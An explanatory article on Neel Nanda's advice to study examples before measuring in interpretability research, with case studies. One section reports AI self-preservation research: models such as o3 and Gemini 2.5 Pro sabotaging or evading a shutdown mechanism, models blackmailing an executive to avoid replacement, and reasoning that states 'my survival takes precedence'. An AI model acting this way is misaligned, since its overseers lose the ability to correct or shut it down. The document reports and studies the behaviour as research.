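# Neel Nanda's advice to study examples first and measure second

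## What Nanda advises, and where he says it

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how an AI model works by examining its weights (the numbers set during training) and activations (the numbers the model computes while processing an input). In several 2025 posts on how to do research in this field, Nanda advises newcomers to work out what a model is doing by looking closely at examples, and then to test the resulting claim with systematic measurement.

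Nanda trained as a mathematician. MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research in which he supervises newcomers, says on its page *AI Interpretability* that he worked on interpretability at the AI company Anthropic and then independently. By July 2025 he had mentored 50 junior researchers, and MATS has since put the number at about 60. His advice comes from that supervision, and he warns that it may not suit everyone. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that the argument for interpretability research he finds most convincing is that people who understand a potentially dangerous thing are probably safer than people who don't.

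### Two kinds of evidence

Qualitative evidence is what a researcher learns by inspecting particular cases, such as a single prompt, a handful of model outputs or the texts that activate a feature. Quantitative evidence is a measurement over many cases, such as a rate, an error or a score against a baseline (the simpler or standard alternative that a method must beat).

Some language models have answered that 9.8 is smaller than 9.11. In his September 2025 guide, *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, Nanda mentions this mistake as one of the odd failures that interpretability should be able to explain. Suppose a researcher wants to explain it. She asks a model the question once and reads its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer. The text compares software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.8, so she suspects the model is treating the decimals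 as version numbers. She adds to the prompt that both numbers are lengths in metres, and the answer flips. This evidence is qualitative and concerns one prompt. For quantitative evidence, she would write a thousand pairs of decimals, give each to the model with and without the remark about metres, and compare the error rates.

Both the examples and the measurements can come from a model's behaviour rather than its internals. Nanda tells newcomers that the right first step is often just to talk to the model and watch how it behaves, and he asks them not to dismiss such "black-box" methods as lacking rigour. He cites a project he supervised on whether leading models that seemed to protect themselves from shutdown were really doing so. The project began with simple black-box techniques, and those were enough.

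### The four stages

In *How I Think About My Research Process*, posted on 26 April, Nanda (2025) divides a project into ideation, exploration, understanding and distillation. He says this scheme has worked for him and others, but does not claim it is the definitive way to do research.

Ideation means choosing a problem or an area. It can take a long search, but for a first project Nanda recommends getting a problem from a mentor.

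Exploration is the stage of gathering information before there is a definite hypothesis. A project might start from a question as loose as what changes in a language model during chat fine-tuning, the extra training that turns it into an assistant. The goal is to gain what Nanda calls "surface area" on the problem, which roughly means enough contact with it to start seeing the right questions. In the September guide, he says he thinks researchers often spend more than half of a project trying to figure out what is happening. To avoid drifting, he suggests making a new plot every few minutes when experiments are quick, and switching to another approach after two hours without learning anything. He thinks junior researchers who feel stuck early on believe they are in the understanding stage and ought to have a hypothesis and an obvious next step, when they are still exploring.

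The understanding stage begins once the researcher can write down a hypothesis and has some idea of what evidence would count for or against it. The loose question about chat fine-tuning, for example, might narrow to whether the model stores a summary of the user's prompt at the special marker that ends the user's turn. Her goal is now to convince herself that the hypothesis is true or false.

In distillation, the researcher reduces the findings to a few claims and gathers the evidence that would convince a sceptic. Nanda asks for stronger evidence here than researchers need to convince themselves, partly because an outsider has not seen everything the researcher saw. He typically tells the people he supervises to start writing a month before a conference deadline, since a draft tends to expose missing experiments while there is still time to run them.

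He assigns the two kinds of evidence to these stages in the next post of the same sequence, which deals with mindsets. During exploration, he writes, it is "totally fine" to work with case studies and qualitative data, such as a deep dive into a single prompt. Believing something false for a while does little harm at this stage, provided the researcher moves fast and keeps trying to disprove her own beliefs. During understanding, he wants the work to be more quantitative. Anyone who must still use case studies should pick them at random, or at least look at several if there are few to choose from, because it is so easy to cherry-pick the cases that best fit a claim without meaning to.

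"Qualitative first, quantitative second" is a fair summary of Nanda's advice, but it simplifies what he wrote. He lets researchers rely on case studies during exploration, but he doesn't ask them to put off measuring until exploration is over. His list of things to try when stuck includes reading examples from the dataset, changing the prompt, and training a probe (a simple classifier that detects a concept from the model's activations). The stages differ in how much a researcher can conclude from a case study.

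### From the 2023 interview to the 2025 guide

Nanda had described an earlier form of the scheme, with three modes of research, in a 2023 podcast, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*. In one mode, he has a guess about what is going on inside a model, works out what else should be true if the guess is right, and runs experiments to confirm it. In another, which he called red teaming, an experiment has gone suspiciously well, so he worries about wishful thinking and tries to break his own result. In the third, "trying to gain surface area", he is confused by a system and has no idea where to start, so he plots things and follows whatever makes him curious. He said this last mode had been the most productive for him and that his biggest insights seemed to come from it.

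Exploration, as he described it in 2025, is the old "surface area" mode under a new name, and understanding combines confirming with red teaming. In the interview, though, Nanda gave the modes no fixed order and did not tie either kind of evidence to a mode. When his interviewer objected that he was praising work from hypotheses but had praised openness to surprise on another podcast, Nanda replied that both were right. He said that someone with no idea what is going on will struggle to notice what is surprising, so it helps to have a couple of hypotheses in mind while suspecting that all of them are wrong.

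He was more critical of measurement in 2023 than he was later. He granted that a focus on benchmarks had helped machine learning succeed, but he called the drive to "make number go up" fundamentally the wrong mindset for interpretability. He thought much of the field had inherited from machine learning the belief that understanding was out of reach and that researchers had to settle for summary statistics, single numbers such as a mean or a correlation that describe a whole set of data. He objected to using numbers as a substitute for understanding, but he also complained to The Inside View about people who call a number big without checking what random guessing would have given.

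In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (May 2025), Nanda asks for one to three specific claims, each with evidence to match its strength. He distinguishes existence claims, that something occurs in at least one case, from systematic claims, that it occurs generally, across a wide range of contexts. Claims can also be hedged, when the evidence is only suggestive; narrow, such as that a method is best in certain situations; or guarantees that something always holds. These distinctions explain much of his advice about examples and measurement. For instance, one of his sample claims is that a simple explanation accounts for "a substantial part" of a model's behaviour in some scenario, and we can't learn how large that part is from a single prompt, however closely we read it.

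In the same post, Nanda warns that cherry-picking is especially dangerous in case studies, so researchers should tell readers how they chose their examples and ideally show some random ones too. Researchers therefore return to individual examples at the very end of a project, this time for the reader's benefit.

Nanda states this advice most clearly in his guide of 2 September 2025, in a paragraph headed "Be qualitative and quantitative". He credits benchmarks and measurement with much of the progress of modern machine learning, and an openness to qualitative research with much of the progress of mechanistic interpretability, because "summary statistics lose a ton of information". He thinks the best research looks for an understanding through qualitative analysis and "then validates it with more quantitative methods". The word "then" is about as close as he comes to prescribing an order.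 He thinks a paper with only qualitative or only quantitative methods is probably missing out.

Three months later, Nanda and seven colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that their team had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems more directly relevant to the safety of advanced AI. He added a note about the change at the top of the guide and left the paragraph on evidence in place.

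### What he asks of applicants

Nanda also judges beginners' research when he selects applicants to MATS, a nonprofit that pairs junior researchers with mentors in AI alignment, security and governance. Its latest call is for a twelve-week fellowship starting in January 2027. Each mentor or group of mentors runs a "stream", and Nanda selects people for his mainly on a piece of research, without interviews.

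Under Nanda's call for applications of 30 July 2025, applicants spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice. They then send him a write-up and an executive summary, for which they may take up to two more hours. General study beforehand does not count towards the limit. Around 32 people go on to five weeks of online training, which he calls the exploration phase (distinct from the research stage of the same name). It ends with a two-week research sprint in pairs. About eight people, chosen largely on the basis of the sprint, continue to twelve weeks in person, where each pair writes a paper and meets him for an hour and a half a week. The next round had the same structure. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) gave a deadline of 23 December and an exploration phase for about 32 people from 2 February to 6 March 2026.

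Nanda's ideal application teaches him something new. In it, the applicant identifies a hypothesis, gathers evidence for and against it, and writes up the evidence and analysis clearly. He looks for technical skill, good taste in problems, scepticism and pragmatism, and he tells applicants not to rush the write-up. He doesn't prescribe a ratio of case studies to measurements in the call. But applicants have 12 hours to get from choosing their own problem to a written argument, so they must go through all four stages on a small scale. Nanda considers the task a fairly realistic simulation of research.

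Nanda is just as flexible about technique. MATS's description of his summer 2026 stream mentions deep study of a model's internals alongside simpler methods, such as reading the chain of thought and carefully intervening on it, "whatever is the right tool for the job".

### Exceptions

Nanda qualifies the scheme in several places, allowing researchers to return to earlier stages. He expects them to move back and forth between exploration and understanding, and he thinks a great way to explore is to make a small guess, test it with a quick experiment and then rethink. It is also normal for a researcher to find during testing that the hypothesis was badly posed or that the results are strange, and then she has to explore again for a while. Sometimes researchers see how messy things are only when they write up the work, and even then Nanda does not regard returning to an earlier stage as a failure.

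For an unimportant side claim, or one that was very plausible to begin with, Nanda accepts a shallow case that could turn out to be wrong, because he would rather spend the time on something more interesting.

The exception he repeats most concerns existence claims. One example proves that a thing exists, so the researcher doesn't need to sample at random or measure how common it is. In the post on mindsets, his example is sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations into many features, few of them active at once, which people then try to label. To show that some of these features are multidimensional, a researcher needs to find only one that is. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, his example is self-repair, in which other parts of a model make up for a part that researchers have disabled. A well-known paper on how a small language model picks the right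 name to complete a sentence showed that this can happen. Nanda's one condition is that the example be trustworthy. When a claim rests on a single experiment, a bug in that experiment would invalidate the evidence for it.

Nanda also sees value in reading data by hand alongside measuring it. He thinks several different lines of evidence can support a conclusion far better than many similar experiments, and he considers two experiments more different the less the result of one helps you predict the result of the other. By that test, reading some of the data points can add real support to a quantitative study, though he does not think it is enough evidence for a paper on its own.

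## Why look at examples before measuring

Nanda gives his reasons for starting with examples in several different posts and interviews. Put together, they make an argument with four premises:

1. At the start of a project, the right explanation is usually one that nobody has thought of.
2. A summary statistic can help a researcher choose between explanations she already has, but it rarely suggests a new one.
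3. Inspecting cases is quick, so she learns more per hour that way.
4. Data often have flaws that she will find only by reading them.

If all of this is true, someone who measures first will tend to measure the wrong thing, or the right thing on bad data.

### Hypotheses nobody has thought of

Textbook hypothesis testing starts from a list of hypotheses. Nanda finds this misleading for exploration because it suggests that the researcher can write down every hypothesis. He thinks the researcher should usually assign most of the probability to "something I haven't thought of yet". According to Nanda, much of the work of exploration is finding the right kind of question, for instance by realizing that it matters where a model stores some piece of information. Once the researcher has the question, turning it into a precise hypothesis is often easy.

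Suppose a researcher gives one explanation a 15% chance, another 10%, and leaves 75% for everything she hasn't thought of. She runs an experiment, and the result is nine times as likely under the first explanation as under the second. That is nearly enough to decide between those two. She learns much less about the other 75%, because she can't work out how likely the result was under explanations she hasn't thought of.

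In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn, who work on interpretability at Anthropic, draw the same lesson from the history of science. They write that a physicist of the 1800s who tried to explain how the Sun produces its energy would have missed the answer because nuclear physics was unknown. They contrast this with a modern gravitational-wave experiment that tests general relativity against one specific rival. Physicists can run such a test because they have good reason to think the truth is among a few candidates.

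The premise holds better for newer questions. A beginner who extends a published result, which Nanda recommends as a first project, already has a decent hypothesis and can start testing it fairly soon.

### What a summary statistic leaves out

Olah and Jermyn illustrate the weakness of summary statistics with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. Each has eleven pairs of x and y values. In all four, the mean of x is 9 and its variance is 11, the mean of y is about 7.5 and its variance about 4.1, and the correlation between x and y is about 0.82. The best-fitting straight line is also the same, roughly y = 3 + 0.5x.

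The plots look nothing alike. One is a loose cloud of points around the line. Another is a smooth arch that peaks near x = 11. In a third, ten points lie almost exactly on a shallower line and one sits far above it. In the last, ten points share the value x = 8, and a single point at x = 19 produces the entire correlation.

A researcher who considered only whether y rises steadily with x or is unrelated to it would take a correlation of 0.82 as support for a steady rise in every dataset. She would have no reason to think of an arch or a stray point. Each dataset contains 22 values, but the two means, two variances and correlation fix only five quantities, so datasets with very different shapes can share them. Other statistics would detect each of these oddities, but she would have to suspect the oddity before she thought to compute them.

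Something similar happened at Anthropic with sparse autoencoders. A good sparse autoencoder reconstructs a model's activations accurately from only a few active features. To keep the number of active features low, researchers often add an L1 penalty during training, which grows in proportion to each feature's activation. The penalty also causes shrinkage, where even features that should be strongly active come out too weak.

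In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jermyn and three colleagues describe trying a different penalty, (A/B) tanh(Bx), where x is the activation and A and B are constants. The tanh function is almost linear near zero and then levels off. The penalty therefore pushes a feature on the edge of activating towards zero as hard as an L1 penalty would, but gives a strongly active feature almost no push.

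The team measured the average number of features active at once and "loss recovered", which is roughly how much of the model's performance survives when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activations. The new autoencoders gave a better trade-off between the two, often by a wide margin, but their features were much harder to interpret. The team traced this to features that fired too often, the worst of them more than 10% of the time, and could not fix the problem by adjusting the penalty or the design.

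The average number of active features could miss this because it is the sum of all the features' firing rates. An autoencoder with 50 features that fire constantly has the same average as one with 5,000 features that each fire 1% of the time. Another measurement, such as a plot of the firing rates, would show the difference. But according to Olah and Jermyn, the team had to inspect the features to realise that the statistics had misled it.

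Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) later included a tanh penalty in the team's recommended training set-up, together with an activation function that sets a feature to zero unless its input passes a learned threshold. The inspection had exposed a fault in one family of autoencoders, but it hadn't shown that tanh penalties don't work in general.

Studying examples can also mean looking at numbers one case at a time. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts a project by Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin on what a model learns when developers train it to reason. They compared a reasoning model's predictions with those of its base model, the version before that training, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The two mostly agreed, but they differed greatly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over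 its work. An average over all the tokens would have hidden this pattern. When Venhoff and Arcuschin let the base model continue from "Wait", it backtracked reasonably well, which suggested that it could already backtrack but was bad at detecting when to do it.

### How to look, and for how long

Nanda's methods for exploring are mostly simple. The researcher reads the model's outputs and chains of thought, changes a detail in the prompt and watches what happens. For a feature inside the model, she collects the texts that activate it most strongly and looks for what they have in common. She also plots the same data in many ways.

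The researcher should also read the dataset. Nanda thinks data quality often drives an experiment's results, and that the data is often quite bad. Sometimes most of the work in a project is noticing the flaws and building a better dataset. Formatting can also cause problems. Open models expect different special markers around a user's message, and with the wrong markers a model may perform only slightly worse, so the researcher gets believable scores from a broken experiment.

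Nanda argues that researchers should choose early experiments by how much they can learn per unit of time. A researcher can often read twenty chains of thought in less time than it takes to design a careful benchmark. This premise will probably hold up worst over time, since language models can now write and run a rough measurement in minutes, and Nanda urges researchers to use them heavily for coding.

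Nanda sets time limits to keep exploration from drifting. For small first projects, the limit is two hours without learning anything, and he suggests picking another problem after two or three dead ends. On longer projects, he allows about five hours before a change of approach and two days before the researcher should seriously consider dropping the direction. Before any experiment that takes more than half an hour, he advises her to ask whether there is a faster way to learn the same thing. His own team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A researcher whose time runs out before she finds an objective test for her insights may extend it once, with a new limit.

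Nanda acknowledges that the first few examples can suggest a wrong hypothesis, which then biases how the researcher reads everything else. He regards attachment to one or two ideas as the main way exploration goes wrong. He recommends constantly trying to disprove the favourite hypothesis, asking which anomalies it leaves unexplained, and getting alternatives from a mentor or a language model. He expects that someone who takes in plenty of varied information will notice a mistake.

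That last hope seems optimistic, because a person with a fixed story can fit a lot of varied information into it. Nanda also admits that telling people to be more sceptical doesn't work very well. Quick experiments that could contradict the story are a better safeguard than more reading, and he asks for them during exploration.

Another problem is that no team can read every transcript from a large model's training. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used language models to search for weird behaviour in transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. They found cases where the model suspected it was being tested, and others that looked like frustration. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports one case in which Gemini wrote "My trust in reality is fading".

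This is a fairly good answer to the objection, because such an open search can find things nobody had listed. People still need to read what the graders flag, and some of what the graders don't flag, to learn what the graders miss. The team also found the work much less productive before it had a goal, so reading at random was not enough.

### A model that resisted shutdown

The project Nanda cites as a success for simple methods began with a demonstration by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Palisade found that some models, especially OpenAI's o3, would sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the result concerned him and that he thought it might be real self-preservation, while his manager expected a boring explanation.

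Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated a similar set-up in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model works in a simulated computer terminal, where it runs a command to receive each problem and must submit all its answers at the end. The third time it runs the command, it gets a notice that the next run will shut it down, so it can't both obey and finish the task. The researchers counted the model as complying only if its next action was to run the command.

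The researchers began by reading the reasoning that Gemini wrote just after the notice. Whenever Gemini failed to comply despite advance warning, it wrote that it had to find a way to complete its main task, or at least save its progress. It also often wrote that the shutdown notice might be the real puzzle. One of the researchers, replying to comments on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, compared this to an escape room, where a player who is told that taking the key will end the game early may well assume that getting around the announcement is part of the game.

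They inferred from this that Gemini resisted because its instructions conflicted and didn't make clear which took priority. If so, clearer instructions should remove the resistance, so they changed the prompt and ran each version 1,000 times.

| Version | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown notice may come, with an order to comply | 84% |
| Clear statement that allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
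| The same statement, plus news that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown request comes after the answers are in | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each.

Reading also uncovered a flaw in the measurement. Gemini sometimes stopped without running any command, treating that as the way to accept a shutdown, and the strict scoring counted this as resistance. The researchers therefore told it to keep running the command. They added this instruction at the same time as the statement about precedence, so the rise from 84% to 100% can't be credited to that statement alone.

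The 7% in the original version is also easy to misread, because the other 93% of runs included attempts to submit answers early, save results and read the shutdown script, as well as sabotage. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage. Even a perfect score over 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, by the usual 95% bound. Google DeepMind accepts that resistance might reappear with more runs or in a modified environment.

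Palisade's follow-up found that clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not always eliminate it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their environment, and it worked less well than their own. They took this as further evidence that the behaviour depends heavily on phrasing, and concluded that the environment is too noisy to reveal a mild preference for survival, if there is one. Palisade did not attribute the behaviour to a general survival drive.

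A commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* objected that a model that works out that staying on would help with its task is already reasoning in the way that worries safety researchers, even if an explicit order overrides that reasoning. One author replied that preserving oneself to finish an assigned task is different from seeking to survive in general, and that the former is enough to explain the results. He was much less worried about a goal that a user can override with a plain instruction.

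The commenter is right that a model's obedience to an order is weak evidence of what it would do without one. The version with the late shutdown request is more informative because it keeps the original instructions and removes only the conflict. Gemini complied fully in that version, which is evidence against a drive to survive for its own sake in this environment, but not against self-preservation as a means to an end, which is roughly the researchers' own explanation. The study also doesn't settle other cases, such as an Anthropic test in which models blackmailed an executive to avoid replacement. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that, in a small check on that scenario, Rajamanoharan found that a model would still resort to blackmail when told it was a human.

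### When the reasoning misleads

The shutdown study started from chains of thought, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect the real cause of what it does. In one example that Nanda worked on and described to 80,000 Hours, researchers asked a model whether magnesium has a larger atomic number than aluminium, then swapped the two elements. The model sometimes said yes both times and came up with arguments for each answer, without mentioning the order of the elements.

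Nanda thinks developers train models to write useful reasoning, which is different from honest reasoning. On a hard problem, a model needs the text as a scratchpad, so the text tends to be informative, but on an easy one it can write almost anything. Some tasks that look hard are easy for the model because it has guessed or memorised the answer. He therefore treats a chain of thought as a source of hypotheses that need testing by other means.

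This reply is sound for the shutdown study, where most of the evidence comes from changing the prompts. The study had to rely on those changes because a model hardly needs a scratchpad to decide whether to run one command, so by Nanda's standard the model's reasoning deserved limited trust.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda later co-authored, shows how badly a reader could go wrong without such tests. The researchers studied the blackmail scenario with four reasoning models. For each model, they took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and had the model rewrite each chain 100 times from each sentence onwards. Some chains contained lines such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which any reader would take to be the motive.

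But these statements were the easiest kind to remove, and the idea stopped coming back after about one to four rewrites. Removing it altogether barely changed how often the model chose blackmail over milder responses. The KL divergence between the two sets of outcomes was only about 0.001 to 0.003, where zero means identical distributions. Sentences in which the model formed its plan had a larger effect. The result shows that the stated motive did little, though it doesn't rule out a motive that the model never writes down.

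Macar and colleagues also studied causes that leave no visible trace. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a wrong answer, and picked 40 chains of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they pasted longer and longer openings of each chain into a prompt that had no hint, and sampled 100 answers each time. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. Across the full set of responses, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint, a difference that a reader couldn't detect from one chain of thought.

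## Why measure afterwards, and how

A researcher who forms a hypothesis after reading twenty examples will choose one that fits them. Those examples would fit whether or not the hypothesis is true, so they can't test it. She needs to test it on examples she hadn't seen when she formed it.

New cases help less if the researcher picks them herself. If she believes that a feature detects legal text, she may stop scrolling when she reaches a contract, count a parking notice as legal and dismiss a recipe as noise. She can defend each choice and may not notice that they all favour her hypothesis. Random sampling prevents her from choosing the examples, and writing down a definition of "legal text" beforehand removes most of her discretion in classifying them.

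Nanda adds that an exciting result is more likely to be false than a dull one, because most true results are not exciting and a fair number of false ones are. Suppose that 50 of 100 new results are true, and that 5 of the true ones and 20 of the false ones are exciting. An exciting result then has a 20% chance of being true (5 of 25), and a dull one has a 60% chance (45 of 75). These numbers are invented, but it is reasonable to assume that false results are exciting more often, since a bug can produce an effect that doesn't exist in reality. Nanda estimates, from impression rather than a count, that insufficient scepticism makes at least half of papers basically useless.

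### The BERT illusion

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed how badly the strongest examples can mislead. They studied BERT, a language model from 2018 that turns a sentence into 768 numbers, each the activation of one neuron in the last layer. They gave it 624,712 sentences from four datasets: questions from the website Quora, two sets of text from Wikipedia, and online novels. They then took a neuron and a dataset, and read the ten sentences that activated the neuron most.

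In the Quora dataset, neuron 221 responded most to questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia datasets, its top sentences began with a date and described historical events. In the novels, its top sentences described characters pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who looked at only one of these datasets would have had a clear label for the neuron.

To find out how common this was, the researchers judged whether sets of ten sentences shared a pattern, without knowing which sets were top activations and which were random draws. Two people judged each set. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for neurons (80%) but in only 4 of 29 random sets (14%), so they were not just imagining the patterns. They also both found one in 27 of 33 sets (82%) for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons, so by this test a neuron was no more meaningful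 than an arbitrary mixture. The patterns also changed with the dataset, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different ones.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to three causes. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the most extreme sentences in any direction differ from one dataset to the next. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so a neuron's top ten sentences often resemble each other whatever the neuron does. Finally, some annotators saw patterns far more readily than others, with one averaging 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

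Some patterns did hold across datasets. In any single dataset, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this in all four datasets, but that is still far above chance. The researchers advised others to test an interpretation on several datasets.

Later papers used the phrase "interpretability illusion" for a different problem, in activation patching, where a researcher copies part of a model's activations from one run into another to see what changes. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), which Nanda supervised, warned that patching a chosen direction can suggest a false explanation. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even good explanations count as illusions under the 2023 paper's definition, and that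 the cases it found in practice came from its training and evaluation methods. This dispute is about interventions and doesn't affect the BERT result.

### An invented example: the legal-text feature

Suppose a researcher reads the 20 texts that activate a feature most strongly. All 20 are legal texts, so she labels the feature "legal text". She then takes two more measurements and compares the feature with a simple rule that flags any text containing "plaintiff", "defendant" or "pursuant to". All the numbers here are invented.

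| Test | Feature | Keyword rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20 strongest activations | 20 legal | Does not rank texts |
| 20 random texts from all those it picks out | 12 legal (60%) | 17 legal (85%) |
| 200 legal passages | Picks out 50 (25%) | Picks out 120 (60%) |

The first row covers only the feature's strongest activations, and it is also where the label came from. If she had claimed only that the feature sometimes fires on legal text, one of these examples would have been enough.

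The second row shows how often a text is legal when the feature fires at all. With only 20 texts, the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%. If she had drawn 200 and found the same share, it would run from about 53% to 67%. Even 39% would be well above chance if only 2% of the texts in the dataset were legal, so the feature has something to do with law. But 8 of the 20 texts were not legal, so "legal text" is a poor description of the feature.

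In the third row, the feature catches a quarter of the legal text, and the keyword rule catches more than twice as much. The keyword rule may also raise fewer false alarms, but its score of 17 out of 20 has an interval of about 64% to 95%, which overlaps with the feature's, so she needs a larger sample to be sure.

Next, she should read the eight texts that were not legal. If they are board-game rules and safety standards, the feature may respond to statements of what people must do. Because this new hypothesis came from those eight texts, she has to test it on others. The feature might instead respond to the keywords, so she can also check whether it fires on legal passages without them and on non-legal texts that contain them.

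### Nanda's checks

Nanda thinks interpretability researchers are especially prone to leaving out comparisons like the keyword rule. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, he says that "decent" results show only that a method works at all, which is a much weaker claim than saying it is worth using. For example, researchers who steer a model by adding a vector to its activations should show that this works better than changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives. He also wants researchers to put real effort into the baseline, because they naturally spend more time tuning their own method.

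If a method changes three things about standard practice, Nanda wants the researcher to remove them one at a time and measure again, because a score for the complete method can't show which changes matter. His example is RMU, a technique for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. According to the original paper, RMU worked by finding a meaningful direction in the model's activations. Researchers later found that a random vector did just as well, provided it was large enough to disrupt the model.

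Nanda wants a write-up to include random samples of the data as well as randomly chosen examples of the results, so that readers can check the data's quality themselves. He also asks researchers to record which results they obtained before they formed a claim and which they obtained afterwards, because it is easy to fit a story to a known result, while a prediction made in advance could have failed.

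A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Many fields accept any result with a p-value below 0.05. Nanda thinks researchers probably shouldn't, and for exploratory work he distrusts any result with a p-value above 0.001, because there are so many possible hypotheses. If a researcher tests 1,000 features that have no effect, about 50 will pass the 0.05 threshold by chance, but only about one will pass 0.001.

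Nanda supports this by quoting psychology figures from Gordon and colleagues (2021). In 103 replication attempts, 74% of findings with p-values of 0.005 or less replicated, against 28% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. They are a good reason to distrust results just under 0.05, but they don't establish 0.001 as the right threshold, and psychology may differ from machine learning. Nanda says that such tests are fairly rare in machine learning. When a researcher can easily generate thousands of outputs, even a trivial effect can pass a strict threshold, so she should also report the effect's size.

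### Language models as raters

Some qualities, such as whether a reply sounds happy, are hard to detect with keywords, and a researcher can read 20 replies but not 20,000. In 2025, Nanda recommended using a language model to measure such qualities. He suggested an exercise in which a newcomer has one model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, takes the difference between a second model's average activations on the two sets, and adds that difference to the second model's activations while it writes. A language model then rates how happy the replies seem, and the rating should go up.

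To do this well, the researcher first reads some outputs and writes down what counts as happy, including borderline cases. She then gives the rater replies from both conditions in a random order, without saying which is which. The result is only as reliable as the rater, so she must also check the rater's judgments against human ones.

Suppose a rater flags 120 of 1,000 replies for some fault. A person who can't see the rater's verdicts reads 100 of the flagged replies and finds the fault in 80, then reads 100 of the unflagged ones and finds it in 5. That suggests about 96 real cases among all the flagged replies and 44 among the rest, so the true rate is about 14% rather than 12%, and the rater missed nearly a third of the cases. The rater still agrees with the person on about 93% of replies, but this is not very impressive, because a rater that never flagged anything would agree on 86%.

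The 5 missed cases are also a small sample. The 95% interval for the number missed among all 880 unflagged replies runs from about 19 to 98, so the researcher should read more of those replies. This uncertainty matters a lot when the grader is used to measure a rate, but less in an open search for strange behaviour, like Google DeepMind's 2025 search of Gemini transcripts, where one good find is useful even if the grader misses others.

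Human readers make mistakes too. In the BERT study, the two annotators disagreed about whether there was a pattern in 38% of the random sets. At least two people should label the sample, because a rater can't be expected to agree with one reader more than the readers agree with each other. If the researcher rewrites the rater's instructions after seeing its mistakes, she needs a new sample for the final check. She should also check the rater separately in each condition. For instance, if the added vector makes a model use more exclamation marks, a rater that mistakes them for happiness will report a false success.

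### Measuring a mechanism: the grokking paper

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) went from a surprising pattern to a precise test. They studied grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and learns to handle new ones only much later. Their network had to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs. It soon answered those perfectly but did badly on the others until about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

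In the early work, Tom Lieberum, one of the researchers, noticed that activity inside the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. A Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves, showed that the trained network relied on only five frequencies, numbered 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Nanda worked out an algorithm that would explain this. The network places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is one of the five frequencies. It then combines the angles for a and b using identities such as

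cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

This handles the remainder, because 120 and 7 fall on the same point of the circle. For each possible answer c, the network computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct. Adding these values across the five frequencies gives the correct answer a clearly larger total than the others.

The algorithm makes predictions that the researchers could check. A weighted sum of those five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network perform much worse. Removing all the other frequencies reduced its loss, a measure of error, by 70%.

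They then built two measures to follow the algorithm through training:

- Restricted loss is the network's loss when its output keeps only the waves that the algorithm uses, at the five key frequencies, and a constant. It falls as the algorithm starts to work.
- Excluded loss is its loss on the training examples when the output lacks the key frequencies. It is low while the network relies on memory, and it rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm.

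| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

Test loss alone suggests that the network learned to add suddenly, around epoch 10,000. The two new measures show that the algorithm had been forming for thousands of epochs. The sudden improvement came when a training penalty on large weights removed what the network had memorised.

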